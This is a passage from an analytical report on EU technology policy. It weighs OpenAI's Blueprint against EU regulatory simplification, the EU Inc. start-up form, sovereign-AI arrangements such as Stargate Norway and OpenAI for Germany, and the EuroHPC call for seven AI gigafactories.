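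The data bill could matter even more to OpenAI. It would confirm that training AI can be a "legitimate interest" under the GDPR, a legal ground for using personal data without consent. OpenAI's legal ground for training on such data was one of the issues in the Italian case. A European Commission roadmap lists only part of the digital package as adopted, on 29 June 2026, which leaves the data bill outstanding.

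### EU Inc.

The single legal form for start-ups became known as "EU Inc.", or as the "28th regime" because it would exist alongside the company laws of the 27 member states. Von der Leyen outlined it in January 2026. Euronews (2026) reported that a founder could register a company online in about 48 hours and run it under the same conditions throughout the EU. As of February, the Commission intended to present the proposal before a March summit, and EU leaders wanted rapid progress during 2026 and 2027.

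Even that schedule left little chance of meeting OpenAI's 2026 deadline, since Parliament and the Council still had to negotiate the text. The AI bill, which mainly changed some dates, took more than seven months. OpenAI had also asked for common tax rules, which are harder to agree on because every member state can veto them.

### Whom simpler rules would help

Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, and Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, argued in an April 2025 article that deregulation would mostly help large technology companies. PYMNTS contrasted the article with the Blueprint, but Schaake and von Thun were criticizing the Commission's policy, and their article does not mention OpenAI.

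*Europe Is Fighting the Wrong Tech Battle* (2025), a reprinted article in Social Europe, argues that looser rules would leave Europe dependent on American chips, cloud services and other infrastructure, and give the owners of that infrastructure more freedom to exploit this dependence. It recommends strict enforcement of competition law and the Digital Markets Act to make room for European challengers. After the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, von Thun (2025), in *Europe’s tech deregulation destined to backfire*, rejected the idea that heavy regulation explains Europe's shortage of technology giants.

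European start-ups have a different complaint. The European AI Forum's *Digital Omnibus (Digital Package on Simplification)* (2025) says that duplicate paperwork, overlapping transparency duties and inconsistent enforcement burden small firms disproportionately. Fixed costs do weigh more heavily on small firms. If documenting a product costs €100,000, OpenAI will hardly notice, but a start-up with ten employees may have to do without an engineer.

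The two sides are partly talking about different rules. Removing duplicate paperwork helps small firms most, and Schaake and von Thun's argument doesn't depend on keeping it. Weakening the safety duties for the most capable models would help about ten companies, most of them American, but would do little for a start-up that builds on someone else's model. The Fortune commentary blames Europe's divided markets, scarce capital and harsh bankruptcy laws more than its digital rules. On that view, OpenAI's request for a common legal form for start-ups was sound, but its broader call to rethink AI regulation addressed the wrong problem.

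Schaake and von Thun are less convincing on the high-risk rules. These apply to any company selling hiring or medical software, including many European ones, so relaxing them would not mainly benefit large American companies.

### Requests and results

Since the Blueprint, the EU has postponed part of the AI Act and started work on a common company form. Both resemble what OpenAI asked for, but many others were asking too, so the changes can't be traced to any one of them. DIGITALEUROPE had been campaigning for changes to the AI Act since early 2025 and published detailed recommendations that June. In the same month Poland, which then chaired the Council, made simpler digital rules a priority, according to the European Parliament (2026). In October Meta (2025) based its submission to the Commission on the Draghi report, which the Blueprint had also used.

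A better test of influence is a more distinctive request, such as the 2030 grace period for small firms. The EU instead adopted a postponement that ends earlier, covers companies of every size and applies to the high-risk systems that the grace period would have left out. OpenAI itself claims little credit, describing EU Inc. in Blueprint 2.0 as a proposal that it "supported".

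## Gigafactories, national agreements and the dispute over sovereign AI

Simpler rules make it easier to sell AI in Europe, wherever it comes from. The Blueprint promised more than that with its slogan, "by Europe, in Europe, for Europe". A data centre in Bavaria would satisfy "in Europe", and any service that Europeans find useful would arguably satisfy "for Europe", but "by Europe" is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's American models.

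OpenAI did not use the word "sovereign" when it announced the Blueprint. Nine months later, in Blueprint 2.0, it asked the EU to define "sovereign-compatible operating models". It meant locally governed systems, with clear rules on oversight and control, that still give Europeans access to the most advanced models. OpenAI was offering to run its models under European conditions, not to give Europeans ownership of them.

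Sovereign AI is AI that a country controls, but people disagree about how much of it the country must control. There are at least six layers:

- Site and energy: who owns the data centre, and where its power comes from.
- Chips: who designs and makes them, and who could withhold them.
- Data: where the operator stores and processes what users enter.
- Legal jurisdiction: whose courts and authorities can give the companies orders.
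- Operation: who runs the systems, and could keep them running if a supplier left.
- Model: who develops it, and decides when to change, reprice or withdraw it.

Control of the data layer does not give legal control, because the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lets US authorities demand data that an American company controls even if the server is in Frankfurt.

### OpenAI for Countries and Stargate Norway

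In May 2025, a month after the Blueprint, OpenAI launched its own programme for governments, OpenAI for Countries. Under it, the company signs agreements on data centres, access to ChatGPT and skills. OpenAI's policy paper *Ideas to Power Democratic AI* (June 2025) says it does this "in coordination with the US government".

Some of the European agreements involve no data centre. In Estonia, about 20,000 secondary-school students and 3,000 teachers gained access to ChatGPT Edu starting in September 2025. Greece is piloting it in selected upper-secondary schools. These agreements may help teachers and students, but they don't give either country control over any of the six layers.

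Stargate Norway, announced in July 2025, was far more ambitious. The British cloud company Nscale would build a data centre at Narvik, in the far north, and was expected to own it equally with the Norwegian investor Aker. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway* gives a planned capacity of 230 megawatts, with hopes of adding 290 more, and a target of 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026. OpenAI would be an "initial offtaker", or early customer, and Quartz (2026) reported that it wanted roughly half the capacity.

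The partners presented Narvik as Europe's first AI gigafactory, according to ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?* But the site could not have been one of the EU's gigafactories, because Norway is outside the EU, though it applies the GDPR as a member of the European Economic Area. Under the plan, Europeans would control the site, its hydropower and its operation, but the chips and OpenAI's models would be American.

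OpenAI never concluded the deal. In April 2026 Microsoft agreed to rent 30,000 more Nvidia chips at Narvik, in addition to an earlier $6.2 billion commitment, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026). The new rental starts in 2027. OpenAI now plans to use capacity there through Microsoft. Techzine's *OpenAI scales back Stargate in Europe; Microsoft fills the gap* describes this arrangement as cheaper.

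OpenAI also backed out of Stargate UK, another project outside the EU, and Google is taking over Nscale's London data centre. The Decoder's *OpenAI's European Stargate plans shrink as Microsoft and Google take over capacity* links these decisions to a wider retreat, in which OpenAI cut its infrastructure plans from $1.4 trillion to about $600 billion.

Narvik is somewhat reassuring for a country considering such a deal, because it shows that a data centre's operators can find another customer, although the replacement there was also an American company. It also shows how little the original announcement committed OpenAI to.

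### OpenAI for Germany

The German project is smaller and aimed at the public sector. In September 2025, OpenAI and the German software company SAP announced OpenAI for Germany. It would give officials and researchers access to OpenAI's models through Delos Cloud, an SAP subsidiary that runs on Microsoft's Azure cloud platform (SAP, 2025). SAP planned to expand Delos to 4,000 AI chips, enough to serve many users but a small fraction of the number in a gigafactory.

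| Layer | Who would control it |
|---|---|
| Site and energy | Delos and its German suppliers |
| Chips | American designers |
| Data | Delos, in Germany |
| Legal jurisdiction | Germany for Delos; the United States for OpenAI and Microsoft |
| Operation | Delos, using Microsoft's software |
| Model | OpenAI |

Germany's main gain would be control over its data. A tax office could have a model summarise a case file without sending it to a server abroad, and Delos could deny Microsoft's and OpenAI's staff access to the file. That would also reduce the data's exposure to the CLOUD Act, which covers only data that an American company possesses or controls.

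If the US government stopped Microsoft and OpenAI from supplying Germany, Delos could probably keep operating its machines for a while, but it would lose security updates and new models. A contract can require a supplier to give notice before leaving, but it can't override a US government order. Germany would have only a customer's influence over the models.

OpenAI and its partners planned to launch the service in 2026. In January, Blueprint 2.0 said they had "launched" OpenAI for Germany, probably referring to the announcement. It is unclear whether officials were using the service by December. According to Ernicke, in *Deutschland-Ausbau*, OpenAI had yet to achieve its larger ambitions in Germany in August, when Sam Altman announced a second German office, in Berlin, and was still promoting OpenAI data centres in the country.

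### The call for seven gigafactories

The EU had meanwhile been preparing its own sites, but EuroHPC first needed a mandate to support gigafactories. The Commission proposed one in July 2025 (Council of the EU, *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards EuroHPC*, 2025), and the Council adopted it in January 2026 as Regulation 2026/150.

The regulation lets the EU either help pay for a site's computing equipment or promise to buy computing time once the site is running. For the call that opened on 30 July 2026, the EU chose to buy computing time. This protects taxpayers if a site never opens, but companies must first raise billions of euros for construction themselves. Public authorities then pay them over five years.

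The call covers up to seven gigafactories of two sizes. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) sets these terms for each site:

| | Medium site | Large site |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum chips, first phase | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum chips, full size | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money, first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| Further EU money, at most | €400 million | €800 million |

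EuroHPC counts chips in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, which came out in 2022. A newer chip can count as several H100s, so a "100,000-chip" gigafactory may contain far fewer physical chips. JUPITER, the German supercomputer behind the EU's most powerful AI factory, already has the equivalent of about 24,000 H100s, and the first phase of a medium gigafactory could be almost the same size.

The press reported a €30 billion programme. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, divided this into about €10 billion of public money and €20 billion from private investors, and pointed out that only about €1 billion was committed. This is the EU's share of the first phase. Member states must at least match it, bringing public money for that phase to at least €2 billion. The EU's other €4 billion depends on its next long-term budget, which starts in 2028, and member states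 would have to match that too.

The EU will also pay no more than 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment. To draw the full €5 billion, the seven consortia would together have to buy about €29 billion of equipment. The programme therefore reaches its €10 billion maximum only if private investors put in roughly the €20 billion expected of them.

### The wait for bids

Eighteen EU countries had signed the agreement to buy computing time jointly, according to eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories*. Portugal was preparing to bid for a gigafactory at the port of Sines, with up to €200 million of public money, according to The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026). In Germany, Deutsche Telekom and Schwarz Group, the owner of Lidl, were considering a joint bid. An earlier attempt, which also involved SAP, Siemens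 and the cloud company Ionos, had failed in summer 2025 because the companies could not agree, according to heise's *Deutsche Telekom and Schwarz Group*.

In September 2025 von der Leyen called the private sector's response to the gigafactory plan "overwhelming". Thirteen months later, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that the EU had received no bids and had moved the deadline from 12 November to 3 December. The lack of bids is weak evidence of failure, because the original deadline was still three weeks away and companies bidding for large contracts usually submit at the last moment. However, the companies' earlier expressions of interest did not commit them to spending €4–5 billion.

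On 5 November EuroHPC extended the deadline for medium sites again, to 4 February 2027, but kept 3 December for large ones. It said in its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (EuroHPC JU, 2026) that member states needed time to finish their budget procedures and commit money. Governments therefore caused at least part of the delay. Two days after the deadline for large sites, it was still unclear whether anyone had bid.

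EuroHPC had hoped to choose the winners in early 2027 and have the sites running within 18 months, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). That would have meant mid-2028, but the medium sites will now probably open in late 2028 at the earliest.

### What non-European companies may do

EuroHPC requires a gigafactory's coordinator to be an EU entity under European control that actually directs the project. The site must be in a member state. The coordinator's or host's own staff must run the core systems from within the EU, and the data from those systems must stay in the EU under a member state's jurisdiction.

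OpenAI, which had expressed interest in joining a consortium, could therefore not be a coordinator, but it could still be a customer. EuroHPC allows a gigafactory to sell capacity to "anchor customers", large buyers whose contracts make the site financially viable. These may include the big American cloud companies. An anchor customer can run its own part of the site, and its services need not meet the general sovereignty conditions. A gigafactory could thus have one section under European control and another that Microsoft runs for its own clients, with users screened in both.

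In March, the German AI association KI Bundesverband (2026) asked EuroHPC to reject any consortium in which non-European cloud companies held a dominant position. The rule on coordinators only partly meets this request. A consortium can still depend on such companies for revenue, although bidders must explain how they would bring in more European customers over time.

American companies can also supply the technology. Bidders must plan for European-controlled cloud and AI software by the fourth year of operation, but EuroHPC only encourages them to use European chips. The Commission signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure chips for the consortia, according to CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*. This is realistic, since no European company makes a chip that could replace Nvidia's best at this scale, but it means the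 EU's flagship sovereignty project will depend on the United States for chips, as OpenAI for Germany does.

The EU could end up paying for OpenAI's models. Public authorities will initially use 50% of their computing time at medium sites, and 40% at large ones, for ready-to-use services. EuroHPC's description of these services includes access to hosted models, "either open-source or commercial", and does not require the models to be European.

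### Whether Europe would become a host for American AI

Critics of OpenAI's approach fear that Europe would provide the land, electricity, public money and customers while American companies kept the technology and most of the profit. They could cite OpenAI's June 2025 paper, which described infrastructure as vital to ensuring that AI worldwide "is based on American rather than PRC technology" (PRC stands for the People's Republic of China). In the same sentence, OpenAI called building that infrastructure a chance to reindustrialise the United States.

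OpenAI was comparing America with China there, not arguing against European AI. In the foreword it urged the Commission and member states to be ambitious about gigafactories. A European government that sees China as the greater danger might also accept the argument. But the paper treats allies as places to build and as users of American systems, so it is hard to read as a plan for AI "by Europe".

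OpenAI responded to the demand for more control in Blueprint 2.0. It works with local partners such as SAP, and it lets organisations using ChatGPT Enterprise or ChatGPT Edu keep their data and have their requests processed in the EU. Europeans get some of the best models available without waiting for a European company to match them. This is a serious argument for a hospital, whose most pressing concern is where patient records go. A weaker model could make its work less accurate every day, whereas the US government may never cut off access.

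OpenAI's answer deals well with control over data and partly with control over operation, but it does not change who controls the chips and the model. OpenAI also remains subject to American law when it stores data in the EU. How much this matters depends on the use. A town council that drafts newsletters with ChatGPT can switch to another model in an afternoon, but a tax authority that has spent three years building its procedures around one model would take much longer, which would give its supplier bargaining power when the contract came up for renewal. Governments could reduce this risk by requiring their software to work with more than one model.

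The case for inference close to users is stronger on these grounds than on speed. Users enter their most sensitive material during inference, when they ask a model about a patient or a contract, so a local site protects data that a distant one would expose. A data centre that runs OpenAI's models this year can also run a European model next year, provided that Europeans own it and have not promised all of its capacity to one customer. OpenAI's call for more inference capacity could therefore leave Europe with a lasting asset.

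A related problem for gigafactories is finding enough customers. If member states only match the EU's contribution, public purchases will equal at most 34% of the cost of the computing equipment. The price of computing time must also cover buildings, electricity and staff, so public authorities will probably get less than a third of the capacity, and other customers will have to buy the rest.

Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) argues that this will probably include the companies the EU wants to depend on less. It cites a Commission estimate that Amazon, Microsoft and Google will account for around 65% of demand for data centres in Europe by 2028. American investors already finance much of the sector's growth. Open Future also doubts that European developers, researchers and public bodies will need computing on this scale, and thinks the EU should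 have settled that before committing to such large sites.

The EU argues in its defence that demand rarely appears before there is capacity to serve it. A start-up can't plan to train a large model on chips that do not exist, and an American customer's rent could keep a site open until European customers arrive. That is plausible if the American contracts are short, but if they run for 15 years, no capacity will be left for the European customers.

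### Rival plans

Mistral has put forward its own 22-point plan for European AI. Unlike OpenAI, it can offer a model controlled by a European company, but it also relies on American chips and would profit if governments followed its advice. European ownership doesn't guarantee that governments will buy. Gerke (2026) reports in *Rahmenvertrag vom Tisch* that Germany withdrew from a planned framework contract with Mistral and SAP.

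An expert strategy of September 2026 focuses on the amount of computing power and sets a target for Europe of 15% of the world's total. Unlike the Blueprint's 300% increase, this target rises as other regions build. Europe starts from a share of 4% or 5%, so its capacity would have to grow by a factor three to four times as large as the rest of the world's. If capacity elsewhere quadrupled, Europe would need 13 to 17 times what it has now. If companies build all seven gigafactories to full size, the EU's computing power for AI would somewhat more than double.
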